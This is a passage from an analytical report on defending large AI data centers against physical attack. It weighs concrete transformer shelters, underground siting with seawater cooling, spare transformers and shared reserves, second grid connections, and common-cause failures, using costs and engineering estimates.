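Crews also need access to inspect the transformer regularly, and they may one day have to remove it. It can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so builders can make one wall from blocks that a crane can lift away. A closed concrete room traps the heat and smoke of an oil fire, so the shelter needs pressure vents, a drain for burning oil and a system to put out fires. Without these, a fault that would only damage a transformer in the open could destroy one in the shelter.

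An owner can still shelter a transformer. By October 2025, Ukraine had 69 transformers in service under concrete, some built for higher voltages than most American data center campuses use.

### Why coolers are harder to enclose

A concrete building around the outdoor coolers would need openings almost as large as the coolers themselves. The coolers have to release a gigawatt of heat, about 180 times the 5.6 MW that the four large transformers give off together. Dry coolers for the example campus need about 34,000 square meters of surface facing the airflow, while the air inlets for all four transformer shelters total less than 200 square meters.

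Even walls without a roof can reduce cooling capacity. A cooler blows out hot air, and if a wall traps some of it, the cooler draws it back in. On a 40 °C day, with 55 °C liquid entering the coolers, the temperature difference that drives the cooling is only 15 °C. Each degree that the walls add to the incoming air therefore removes about 7% of the capacity. If they add 3 °C, the campus loses 20% of its cooling and has to slow down its computers on hot days. Cooling towers lose capacity in the same way when they draw in their own moist exhaust.

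Sukhomlyn estimated that enclosing one large Ukrainian thermal power plant would require a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor, take about five years and cost tens of billions of hryvnias. Energy companies have instead protected individual parts of their plants. DTEK concentrates on fast repair and spent almost 10 billion hryvnias ($240 million) repairing its thermal plants between 2022 and 2024. Its executive director has said that only air defense may be effective against missile attacks on the plants.

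A campus owner can use the same approach. Overhead nets can stop small drones. Low walls between groups of coolers can block fragments from an explosion in the next group, if engineers first check the airflow. The pumps are compact and move liquid instead of air, so they can go inside a concrete building. Protecting them is a sensible priority because the chips overheat within about a minute if the liquid stops moving. The coolers come in hundreds of interchangeable units, so spending on spares probably adds more safety than spending on walls.

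### What protection is worth

The price of protecting a data center should be compared with the expected damage from an attack. Homeowners decide about sprinklers in the same way, by comparing the price of the sprinklers with the expected damage from a fire, even though a match can burn down a house. People who doubt that data centers can be defended often compare the price of an attack with the price of the building instead, as Harris and Harris do.

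An owner can make the same comparison for the four transformers. Suppose the campus contains $30 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, so each idle month wastes $500 million. Without shelters, an attack that destroys all four transformers stops grid power for about 13 months, even if the factory gives the replacements priority. If the transformers survive in shelters and crews need three months to rebuild the switchgear, the shelters prevent 10 idle months, worth $5 billion.

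Four shelters at the Restoration Agency's high price would cost $40 million, or $120 million if American wages and building rules tripled the price. At $120 million, the owner would break even if the chance of such an attack over the life of the campus were 2.4% ($120 million divided by the $5 billion loss). If the shelters worked only half the time, the break-even chance would be 4.8%. This estimate leaves out backup generators, which would reduce the loss, and the value of lost time in a race, which a government might put far above $500 million a month.

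The price of the attacker's weapon matters more when the defender pays to stop each attack than when it pays once for a shelter that protects against many. A country that fires a $3 million interceptor at every cheap drone will run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. Kudrytskyi recalled in *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* that Russia sent 400 Shaheds at energy sites over the whole winter of 2022–2023, and that by 2025 it was launching 400 in a night.

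### Can an attacker overwhelm the defenses?

An attacker who launches enough weapons can get at least one past air defense. If the defense has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% for five drones and 88% for 20. Real defenses do worse than this in a large attack because each battery can engage only a few targets at a time and has to reload.

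Concrete helps because a drone that gets through no longer destroys a transformer. At the substation Sukhomlyn described, about three quarters of the drones failed to hit, and the shelter withstood the rest. But concrete wears out. Russia now strikes some sites 15 to 20 times, and Shaheds carry up to 90 kilograms of explosive, twice as much as two years earlier, according to UNN. A shelter designed for the drones of 2023 may not withstand those of 2027.

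A determined state can still disable a sheltered substation, but it needs a much larger attack. This matters a lot for a campus in Texas or Louisiana, because China and Russia are too far away to send hundreds of Shahed-type drones there. In peacetime an attacker would have to work secretly, with few people and small weapons, and walls, nets and concrete are good at stopping those. Hardening can therefore take away the attacks that a government could plausibly deny. A state that had to use missiles instead would be openly attacking the United States and risking a war.

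Campuses in the Gulf, eastern Europe or Taiwan are within range of much larger attacks, so Ukraine's experience applies to them directly. They would need air defense as well as concrete. In March 2026, after a drone hit a power plant, Estonia decided to put concrete around parts of its grid, according to Aris.

### Who is responsible for physical defense?

In the United States, the main physical-security standard for the high-voltage grid is CIP-014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory rules for the grid, wrote it after Metcalf, and federal regulators approved it in 2014. The owner of the transmission equipment studies which of its substations could cause instability or cascading blackouts across a wide region if an attack disabled them, and an independent party checks the study. For each critical substation, the owner then assesses the threats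 and writes a security plan, which another outside expert reviews. The standard does not specify walls, shelters or any other particular measure.

Most substations never reach CIP-014's planning stage. The standard covers substations at 500 kV and above. A substation between 200 and 499 kV is covered only if it connects to at least three others and its lines score more than 3,000 points in total, with 1,300 for each 345 kV line. If the example campus's substation has two 345 kV lines, it scores 2,600 and is exempt. Even a substation above the threshold is excluded if its loss would not destabilize the wider grid, though that loss could leave a campus without any power for a year.

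CIP-014 also applies only to transmission owners, so it leaves out power plants and most yards owned by data centers. The substations in Moore County were too small for the standard to cover. NERC reviewed the standard after the attack there and in 2023 advised against extending it to more substations.

Private companies also have little legal power to act against drones. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may be committing a serious crime. Companies cannot legally jam radio signals either. Congress has given the power to disable drones to a few federal departments and, since December 2025, to trained state and local police. A data center's operator can watch for drones and call the police, but they may arrive after the attack is over. A private owner can put up nets and concrete without such authority, which is another reason to prefer them. Only the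 armed forces can defend against missiles, and they have other places to protect.

Responsibility for data centers within the federal government is unclear. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns each to a federal agency. Data centers are not on the list, so parts of them fall under several sectors. The American Security Project points out that no single agency is responsible for analyzing the risks to them or leading the response to an attack. It proposes making AI data centers the 17th sector, with minimum standards for physical security, and spending at least $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses by 2030. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for military and intelligence data centers, but a year later the government had not produced them. In *Data Is Physical;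 Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings and equipment.

A place on the list would not come with money for shelters. Ukraine's regional power companies could not pay for them because the national regulator did not let the companies recover the cost through their prices. Kharchenko said a director who built one anyway would have gone to prison. When Russia began attacking these smaller substations in the autumn of 2025, few had any protection, and the central government had to pay for it. An American utility faces a milder version of this problem, so the data center's owner would probably have to pay. The owner and the utility could include the shelters in the connection agreement before anyone orders the transformers.

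## Can the power supply and the cooling be put underground?

An owner could put nearly all of a gigawatt campus's electrical equipment underground, since hydropower companies have run larger plants inside mountains for half a century. The computers would fit too, but removing their heat by air would take about 140 wide shafts. Water could carry the heat out through a few large pipes, so burial is practical mainly beside the sea, a big river or a deep lake. Even there, digging new caverns would probably delay the project by two to four years.

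Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, that AI data centers are "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground" to escape conventional attack. They add that defending an AI project against sabotage would take enough time and effort to make its developer less competitive.

### Room for the computers

Most underground data centers occupy old mines, caves or military shelters. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls them expensive and not suited to every customer or region. District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026) describes them as a small but growing niche. One of the best known is Pionen, in a former civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm, where diesel engines from submarines supply the backup power.

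Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway is much larger. Its computers sit 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level, in a former olivine mine, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). The investment company 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake for about €300 million, reports 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. BeBeez's figure of 80 MW in use probably combines the two. A gigawatt campus would have 27 times the capacity Lefdal has in operation.

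Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, says in Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that the power supply limits the site more than the space inside the mountain does. The mine has 75 underground halls with 120,000 square meters of floor, according to DCD's *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. Lefdal's standard data hall has three floors and provides 10 to 15 MW, so the 800 MW of computing on the example campus would need 53 to 80 of them. If each underground hall could hold one data hall, the mine would have room for most of the example campus.

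AI equipment is also getting heavier. Andersson expects future units to weigh about 16 tonnes and measure 3 by 6 by 3 meters, so the halls will need wider doors and stronger floors. A mine tunnel built for trucks should be able to accommodate these units.

The Chinese company Tencent has buried only part of its data center in Guizhou province. The site covers about 470,000 square meters, of which just over 30,000 are in tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). The five tunnels hold 50,000 of the 300,000 servers, including those with the company's most important data. Those 50,000 would draw 20 MW if each used 400 watts, a figure that suits ordinary servers better than AI ones. According to a Chinese-language case study by Vertiv, which supplied equipment, Tencent built the site to a high civil-defense standard, and there is a second data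 center outside the caves.

Drone attacks have made burial a more serious option. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Later that month Russia's digital ministry recommended that companies build new strategic data centers underground or in bunkers, as The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports. The ministry wants the protective structures to keep the power supply and cooling running as well as the computers.

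The United Arab Emirates is also reconsidering its planned 5 GW campus and may spread it over several sites, build some of it underground and put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

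### Substations and power stations in rock

Gas-insulated switchgear encloses each conductor in a sealed metal pipe filled with a gas that insulates better than air, usually sulfur hexafluoride. The gap between a 345 kV conductor and the nearest grounded metal can then shrink from 2 or 3 meters to less than 30 centimeters. A yard the size of Abilene's, about 5 hectares, could shrink to between half a hectare and one hectare. This equipment costs more than open switchgear and takes longer to repair, because crews have to open the sealed sections and refill them. Sulfur hexafluoride is also a greenhouse gas more than 20,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide.

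Utilities in crowded cities have used this technology to put very large substations underground. Tokyo has had a 500 kV underground substation since 2000. Shanghai's, which opened in 2010, sits beneath a park in a concrete cylinder 130 meters across and 34 meters deep. Its transformers can carry about 3,000 MVA, two and a half times as much as the four transformers on the example campus.

Power companies have put generators in rock since 1899, when a hydropower plant opened underground at Snoqualmie Falls near Seattle. They did so more often after the Second World War, partly to protect the plants from air strikes.

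| Site | Capacity | Depth | Construction | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai substation, China | About 3,000 MVA | 34 m | About four years | Entrances and vents |
| Churchill Falls hydropower station, Canada | 5,428 MW | 330 m | 1967 to 1974; C$946 million, including its reservoir | Reservoir, water intakes, switchyard |
| Dinorwig pumped-storage station, Wales | 1,650 MW | Inside a mountain | 1974 to 1984; £425 million | Two lakes and their intakes |
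| Manapōuri hydropower station, New Zealand | 854 MW | 200 m | 1964 to 1971; NZ$135.5 million | Lake intake, switchyard |
| Lefdal data center, Norway | 37 MW in operation | 60 m below sea level | Two years from announcement to opening, in an existing mine | Entrance, power lines, fjord water connections |
| Tencent data center, China | About 20 MW in tunnels (estimated) | Inside a 100 m hill | New tunnels combined with natural caves | Most of the servers, staff buildings |

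These power stations also show that large transformers can work underground. Goldisthal, a 1,060 MW pumped-storage station in Germany, has a separate cavern, 120 meters long and 16 meters wide, for its transformers. This keeps an oil fire away from the generators. The example campus's four large transformers give off 5.6 MW of heat at full load, which about 130 liters of water per second could carry away.

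Lefdal's owner chose smaller transformers. When it expanded the supply in 2023, it put 30 MW units in separate halls inside the mountain, partly to keep out drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. Supplying a gigawatt would take 34 of them. They would cost more in total than four large transformers, but they would be easier to truck in, and losing one would remove only 3% of the supply. An owner could also keep a few spares in the same mountain.

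Computers release much more heat than generators. A large generator converts about 98% of the mechanical power it receives into electricity, which leaves the mountain through a cable. Goldisthal's generators therefore release about 20 MW of heat at full output, while a gigawatt campus releases 50 times as much.

### Moving a gigawatt of heat out of rock

Air, water and rock can each absorb heat from a buried campus. The required flow of air or water equals the heat released per second divided by the product of the heat a cubic meter absorbs per degree and the number of degrees it warms.

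| What absorbs the heat | Heat absorbed per m³ for each degree | Rise in temperature | Amount needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1.2 kJ | 15 °C | 55,000 m³ a second |
| Water | 4,190 kJ | 10 °C | 24 m³ a second |
| Rock | 2,200 kJ | 10 °C | 3.9 million m³ a day |

At 10 meters per second, a brisk speed for a ventilation shaft, the incoming air would need about 5,500 square meters of shaft. That is 70 shafts, each 10 meters across, and the outgoing warm air would need at least 70 more. A large underground mine uses perhaps 1,000 cubic meters of air per second, so this campus would need as much air as 55 such mines. If the fans had to overcome a pressure of 500 pascals, they would use about 40 MW. The shafts would also be hard to hide or cover.

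Outside air can cool smaller underground sites. Tencent's site inside a hill has five entrances about 15 meters high, and outside air should be able to cool it for 70% of the year, according to DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. If the entrances are as wide as they are high, half of their area brings air in, and the air moves at 5 meters per second, they could remove about 50 MW of heat. That is more than enough for 20 MW of servers but a twentieth of what a gigawatt campus needs.

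The cooling water for a gigawatt, moving at 3 meters per second, fits through one pipe 3.2 meters across or four pipes 1.6 meters across, plus the same for the return. The pipes can be this small because a cubic meter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic meter of air. An owner far from any large body of water could bury the computers and pipe warm water up to dry coolers on the surface. The chips would be much safer, but the campus would still stop if an attack destroyed the coolers, and replacing all of them would take six months to a year.

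The rock around a mine is naturally cool, but it can absorb heat only until it warms up. The old limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center, stays at 12 to 13 °C, according to Miller. One day's heat from the campus would warm a cube of rock 158 meters on a side by 10 °C, and the campus would need another such cube the next day. After a year, the warmed rock would fill a cube more than a kilometer on a side.

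Heat would also spread too slowly to reach most of that rock. It travels only about 30 centimeters into rock in a day, so warming the whole cube in time would require water channels less than a meter apart throughout it. Ground-source heating systems commonly exchange about 50 watts with each meter of borehole. At that rate, removing a gigawatt of heat would take 20,000 kilometers of boreholes, and the ground around them would still warm up over the years. Rock can therefore delay overheating for a short time after the main cooling fails, but it can't replace the main cooling. A cavern full of cold water would work better, because water absorbs about twice as much heat as the same volume of rock, and pumps can move it to the chips.

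### Sites beside deep water

Lefdal takes water at about 8 °C from a fjord 500 meters deep. The fjord water passes through heat exchangers, where it cools a separate loop of fresh water that cools the computers. Level 3 of the mine has 12 exchangers with a capacity of 7.5 MW each, or 90 MW in total. Cooling a gigawatt would take 134 exchangers of this size. Lefdal shows that the design works underground at a small scale, and other industries have moved much more water than Lefdal does.

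A nuclear plant that produces 1 GW of electricity releases about 2 GW of heat, and many coastal plants pass all of it to the sea. Hinkley Point C, under construction in England, will draw about 120 cubic meters of seawater per second, five times what the example campus needs, through tunnels that extend more than 3 kilometers under the seabed. The tunnels of Japan's Kannagawa hydropower station can carry 510 cubic meters per second.

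The pumps and heat exchangers can stay inside the rock, and the intakes can lie on the seabed, where drones can't reach them. If the owner builds four intakes, each able to carry a third of the flow, the campus could lose any one and keep running. Each would need a pipe about 1.8 meters across. But several intakes in the same bay can fail together. In August 2025 jellyfish clogged the filters at the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and shut down four reactors. Placing the intakes far apart and at different depths reduces this risk. A campus below the waterline also needs valves that can close quickly, because a broken pipe could flood it.

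Rivers are harder to use because they are shallower and the heat raises their temperature. Keeping the warming to 2 °C would require a flow of about 120 cubic meters per second past the outlet, and regulators often tighten limits during hot, dry summers. A lake has to release the heat to the air. It loses roughly 30 watts more per square meter for each degree its surface warms, so keeping the warming to 3 °C would take about 11 square kilometers of surface.

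Some data centers already use lakes in this way. China Daily's *Lake water tames data center heat* describes one in China that sends its warmed lake water back to rivers and uses some of the heat for its offices in winter. Lefdal's owner hopes to warm a salmon hatchery with 20% to 25% of the site's heat. Neither the offices nor the hatchery could replace the lake or the fjord, because the computers produce heat all year, even when nobody needs it.

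Warm seawater can cool new AI chips too. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in two emirates with coasts. The sea there can exceed 30 °C in summer, but that is still cool enough for heat exchangers to serve chips that accept coolant at 45 °C. Abilene and most other inland campuses don't have this option. A company that wanted a fully buried campus would have to choose a site with suitable water and rock, as well as power.

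### Power plants underground

Burning gas needs less air than cooling computers does. An efficient 1 GW gas plant takes in about 1,250 cubic meters of air per second, which requires a shaft cross-section of 125 square meters if the air moves at 10 meters per second. The hot exhaust needs a somewhat larger cross-section. Removing the roughly 500 MW of heat from the plant's steam system would take another 12 cubic meters of cooling water per second.

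Sweden built a similar plant during the Cold War. The oil-fired station at Stenungsund, on the west coast, had a capacity of about 820 MW and stood inside rock, with its chimneys on the surface. With gas, a leak could explode in the closed cavern, so the plant would need strong ventilation and automatic shutoff valves. Putting the plant underground also doesn't protect the pipeline that brings the gas. An underground tank of diesel or oil could keep a plant running for days or weeks without a pipeline, though the exhaust would still have to reach the surface.

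A nuclear reactor needs no combustion air and can run for 18 to 24 months before refueling. France ran a reactor of about 300 MW in caverns at Chooz from 1967 to 1991. But a 1 GW reactor would add 2 GW of heat to the campus's own, and cooling both would take 72 cubic meters of water per second. New reactors in Europe and the United States have also taken a decade or more to build, which is too long for an AI project that needs to start within a few years.

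An underground hydropower station needs no fuel, and the water that turns its turbines also carries away their small amount of waste heat. A data center in the next cavern could draw power from it without an overhead line. But few places have a one-gigawatt underground station whose output is not already in use, and the dam and reservoir are still in the open. The region around Lefdal has up to 1 GW of hydropower and wind power, according to BeBeez, but the wind turbines and most of the lines from the power plants are above ground.

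### What would still be exposed

Burying the campus beside deep water leaves none of its largest equipment exposed. When the example campus is built on the surface, its substation covers about 5 hectares and its dry coolers a few more. Inside a mountain, it might need five tunnel entrances of 100 square meters each, air shafts totaling about 100 square meters for ventilation and the few parts still cooled by air, and two sets of water pipes under the sea. The openings would total less than 1,000 square meters, around a hundredth of the area of the substation and coolers.

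With fewer openings, however, each one matters more. Operators of underground sites often advertise a single guarded entrance, which helps keep intruders out, but if it is blocked, staff can't leave and repair crews can't get in. Separate entrances on different sides of the mountain cost more but are much safer. Lefdal's owner applied this idea to the power cables, which have separate entry points and drilled passages to the transformers, according to Datacenter Forum.

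The grid outside remains exposed too. Overhead lines cross open country for many kilometers, and the utility's nearest large substation may have its own transformers in the open. Crews can usually repair a fallen line in days, but if the substation's transformers are lost, the buried campus could wait as long for grid power as a campus on the surface. The owner would have to pay to protect that substation as well, or connect to two that are far apart. Buried cables, such as the roughly 10 kilometers that carry Dinorwig's power, avoid some of this exposure, but a damaged high-voltage cable can take weeks to repair.

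Depth doesn't guarantee survival either. In June 2025 the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-penetrating bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under roughly 80 meters of rock. Very few countries have such bombs. Even a moderate depth of rock should protect equipment from drones and ordinary missiles much better than the concrete shelters in Ukraine do.

### The price and the delay

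According to Capacity, Lefdal's operator spends 40% to 50% of what an above-ground data center costs, because it uses an existing mine. Miller calls underground data centers expensive. Both can be true if Lefdal's figure covers only the building and Miller also includes new excavation and difficult sites. Chips, transformers and switchgear cost about the same wherever they are. Lefdal also has a commercial reason to present its mine as cheap.

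The cost of new caverns depends mainly on the volume of rock removed. If the example campus needed 120,000 square meters of floor, as much as Lefdal has, with ceilings 10 meters high, its computer halls would take up 1.2 million cubic meters. Access tunnels and space for transformers and pumps might bring the total to 2 million. Manapōuri's second water tunnel, about 10 kilometers long and 10 meters across, cost NZ$200 million around 2002. That was about US$120 per cubic meter, or roughly US$200 at today's prices. Wide caverns in weaker rock, built at American wages, could cost five times as much.

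Excavation would therefore cost between $400 million and $2 billion. Concrete linings, seawater tunnels, ventilation and gas-insulated switchgear might double that, bringing the total to about $1 billion to $4 billion. The first gigawatt of the UAE campus has a budget of $30 billion, so burial would add about 3% to 13% to the cost. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars for a buried data center would make sense only for a project of many gigawatts, where the chips would account for most of the cost.

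The delay is harder to accept. A crew that advances a tunnel of 100 square meters by 4.5 meters a day removes 450 cubic meters of rock a day, so ten crews would need about 15 months to remove 2 million. Testing the rock, getting permits and digging access tunnels could take another year before that. Afterward, the caverns need linings and pipes. Two to four extra years is a reasonable estimate, in line with Shanghai's four years for a much smaller excavation. Using an existing mine avoids most of the digging, and Lefdal opened two years after its announcement. However, few mines are next to both deep water and a gigawatt of electricity.

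An unprotected campus that lost all four large transformers would lose 13 to 15 months if the factory gave the replacements priority. An owner who waited three years for caverns would be certain to lose more time than that, to guard against an attack that might never happen. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection about competitiveness therefore holds, although the objection about size is weak and the heat is manageable at the right site. Burial makes more sense for a government that expects repeated attacks, or for a company that can operate on the surface while it digs.

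The first gigawatt of the UAE's campus will probably go ahead on the original site with some added protection, while officials consider caverns for later phases. In Russia, the telecom company Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel. But a Rostelecom source quoted in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) describes burial as the last of three levels of protection, after keeping a backup copy of the data at another site and spreading the computing over several places.

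## Can transformers, grid connections and whole sites be duplicated?

Four spare transformers for a gigawatt campus would cost roughly a thousandth as much as the campus. If a whole substation were lost, they could shorten the outage from more than a year to about three months. Few owners keep that many, partly because transformers are scarce and a developer can use each new one to open another site. A spare campus would cost as much as the first, so developers instead spread their computing over several working sites. Tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that one model can be trained across distant sites with little loss of speed, though the tests were much smaller than gigawatt scale.

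### What a spare transformer costs

With a fifth large transformer connected in the yard, the example campus could lose one and still run everything. Losing two would leave it with 855 MW, about 15% less than it needs.

Manufacturers don't publish prices for units of this size, so this calculation uses an assumed price of $10 million each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computer hardware. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects up to $47 billion per gigawatt with NVIDIA's newer chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At Epoch AI's rate, the example campus, with 800 MW of computing, would cost about $35 billion. Four spares would add $40 million, or about 0.1%. If they cost three times as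 much, they would add about 0.3%.

The investment firm Bernstein estimates that transformers of all sizes make up about 5% of a data center's cost, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports. Based on that estimate, buying a second copy of every transformer on the example campus, including the 400 small ones, would cost about $1.8 billion, which is an upper limit on the cost of duplicating transformers there.

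A fifth large transformer is worth buying even if nobody ever attacks. Without it, one failure leaves the campus 15% short of power for at least 13 months. If a fully idle month wastes $500 million, as in the estimate for shelters, that shortage wastes about $940 million, so the spare breaks even if the chance of such a failure is just over 1%. Very roughly 0.5% to 1% of large transformers fail from ordinary causes each year, which gives four of them a 10% to 20% chance of at least one failure in five years. The spare is still a good purchase even though crews can repair some of those failures on site.

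### Why owners keep so few spares

Spare transformers make less financial sense for a utility than for an AI developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) that the cost of buying and moving large transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares. Factories also make only about 1.3 large transformers per design (Pereira, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, 2026). A utility with 30 designs would need up to 30 spares to cover them all, whereas an AI developer can order ten identical units and use two as backups for the other eight.

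Developers have a different reason not to keep a spare transformer. A 285 MW transformer can supply about 228 MW of computing, which costs $10 billion to build. If the transformer is the last thing a new site is waiting for, each month it spends in a warehouse leaves that computing idle, at a cost of about $140 million, or 14 times the assumed price of the transformer. A developer racing competitors will usually connect it instead of storing it. That reasoning changes once the transformer shortage eases, or if the government starts to treat an attack as likely.

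Some companies are removing redundancy to save time and money. Microsoft chose the site of its Fairwater campus near Atlanta because the grid power there is reliable. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the AI chips there have no on-site generators, no uninterruptible power supplies and no second set of power cables to each rack. Microsoft expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

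Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta campus cost $24.1 billion. According to Bernstein, generators and turbines account for about 6% of a typical data center's cost and uninterruptible power supplies for another 4%, so Microsoft may have saved around $2 billion by omitting this equipment. That is a reasonable trade-off if outages are accidental, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after an hour without power. But the 99.99% figure is presumably based on the grid's past performance, which includes no attack on this substation.

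### Where to keep a spare, and how long it takes to install

A spare transformer that is already connected can take over within minutes, but it stands in the same yard as the others and could be lost with them. To protect against that, the owner has to store spares elsewhere, perhaps in a guarded building 20 km away. After a loss, crews have to clear the wreck before they can deliver and install the replacement. *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, from the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS S&T), puts transport and installation by ordinary methods at two months or more.

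Preparation can remove some of the delay. The owner can order spares to the same drawings as the originals, pour a foundation for them in advance, and choose a storage site from which the route crosses no weak bridge. During storage, staff have to keep the insulation dry, under oil or dry gas, and test it regularly. Spare bushings belong in the same building because new ones can take two years to arrive.

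The campus also needs spare switchgear. New switchgear took an average of 44 weeks to arrive in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Wood Mackenzie survey in POWER. With breakers and transformers in storage, crews might rebuild a destroyed yard in about three months, ten months sooner than with a priority order from the factory. Four concrete shelters would save about as much time at a similar price. But a replacement installed in the open is as exposed as the transformer it replaced, so an owner who expects repeated attacks should have both shelters and spares.

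### Shared reserves

Several owners can share a reserve, since they are unlikely to all need it at the same time. The table compares the options. The figures for mobile substations are rough engineering estimates.

| Reserve | Who can use it | Installation time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own spares | The owner | About two months | Uncommon beyond one connected unit |
| Utility sharing programs | Mostly large utilities | About two months, once a unit is available | Operating |
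| Rapid-recovery transformers | Whoever buys them | Under six days in a 2012 trial | A few units, no national fleet |
| Mobile substations | Mostly utilities | Days | Common, but usually under 100 MVA |
| National reserve | Utilities and data centers, as proposed | Depends on the design | Proposal |

American utilities run two main programs for spare transformers. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program agree to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack, while Grid Assurance keeps equipment in warehouses for its subscribers. There seems to be no public count of how many transformers either program could send to a campus with the example's voltages. *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) says these programs largely leave out commercial and industrial customers. Ownership of the substation could therefore matter a great deal. A participating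 utility that owns the campus's large transformers can ask for help, but a developer that owns its own substation may have no such right.

The 2012 trial showed how much faster replacement can be. The Department of Homeland Security and its partners built a transformer as three single-phase units, which are much easier to move by road than one large tank. Crews transported, installed and switched on the units in less than six days. EPRI, the utilities' research institute and a partner in the project, says quick replacement matters most when several transformers in the same area are damaged, a likely aim of a coordinated attack. The prototype stepped 345 kV down to 138 kV, so the example campus would need a further stage of transformers to use it. The technology went into commercial use on a small scale, and Con Edison, New York City's utility, later bought similar mobile units. But in 2017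 the Department of Energy advised Congress to rely on industry reserves instead of creating a federal one.

A mobile substation carries a transformer and its switchgear on trailers. Road weight limits keep most of these units small. If each handled 50 MVA, the example campus would need 21 to carry its full load. Two or three could run the cooling pumps and a small part of the computing while crews rebuilt the yard. Few mobile units accept 345 kV, so the campus might need a second, lower-voltage line to feed them.

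One of two proposals for a national transformer reserve is the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's "virtual reserve." The government would promise to buy surplus transformers and would sell them during shortages. Utility Dive compares the promise with the Department of Agriculture's price supports for farmers. But the reserve would be empty until demand fell, so it would not have helped anyone attacked in 2026.

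Under Giamo's proposal, the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, would finance an independent corporation that would immediately start buying transformers and the materials to make them. Data centers could join by paying a fee. Members could draw on the stock after an attack, or for ordinary use if they replaced what they took. The plan is modeled on Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals that the Trump administration announced in February 2026 with a $10 billion loan from the bank. A tenth of that loan would buy about 100 large transformers at $10 million each. Until the new factories open, however, 100 extra orders would make other buyers wait longer.

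Any reserve needs transformers that fit many sites. Pereira (2026) lists three technical solutions: flexible, hybrid and solid-state transformers. Engineers can adjust a flexible transformer's voltage ratio or impedance to suit the site. Solid-state transformers convert voltage with power electronics, but so far they suit much smaller loads. More simply, the largest few AI developers could agree on one design for each common grid voltage, so that each could use the others' spares.

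### A second grid connection

If the campus lost its grid connection, even undamaged transformers would have no power. An owner can pay for a second line from another utility substation. At roughly $2 million per kilometer for a 345 kV line, 50 km would cost about $100 million, which is also small next to $35 billion.

Getting permission takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American utilities take over 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 MW or more. The utility also has to keep a spare gigawatt available to the second substation for an emergency that may never happen. Abilene has two connections, but the 200 MW one could supply only a sixth of the campus if the other failed. A second connection also needs the automatic switching that Heathrow lacked.

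### Why backups fail together

A backup loses most of its benefit if even a small share of failures have a common cause. Suppose each of two transformers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a shared cause, such as a fire that spreads or a defect common to both units. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails and *β* is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, the chance of losing both is about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, that is 0.108%, or about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. A third transformer with the same exposure would barely help, because there would still be a one in 1,000 chance of a shared cause disabling all three. Cutting *β* from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance of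 losing both to about one in 5,000.

A hostile state will look for whatever the units share, so the fraction is much higher for an attack than for an accident. Two power lines may run along the same corridor or start at the same utility substation. Identical transformers can serve as spares for one another, but they can also have the same manufacturing flaw. The 1% is unreliable too, since an attacker can wait until one unit is out for maintenance.

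Duplicate equipment can share the same software flaws, which are easy to overlook because software doesn't appear on a site plan. Amir Zaltzman, a researcher at the security company Claroty, describes flaws his team found in a network card for a popular uninterruptible power supply and in a widely used type of cooling controller. An intruder who reached these devices could shut down servers or stop the cooling. If a campus has 2N pumps but only one kind of controller, the same flaw could let an intruder stop both sets of pumps. The owner can use controllers from different makers, keep them off the networks staff use for ordinary work, install security updates promptly and make sure crews can run the pumps by hand.

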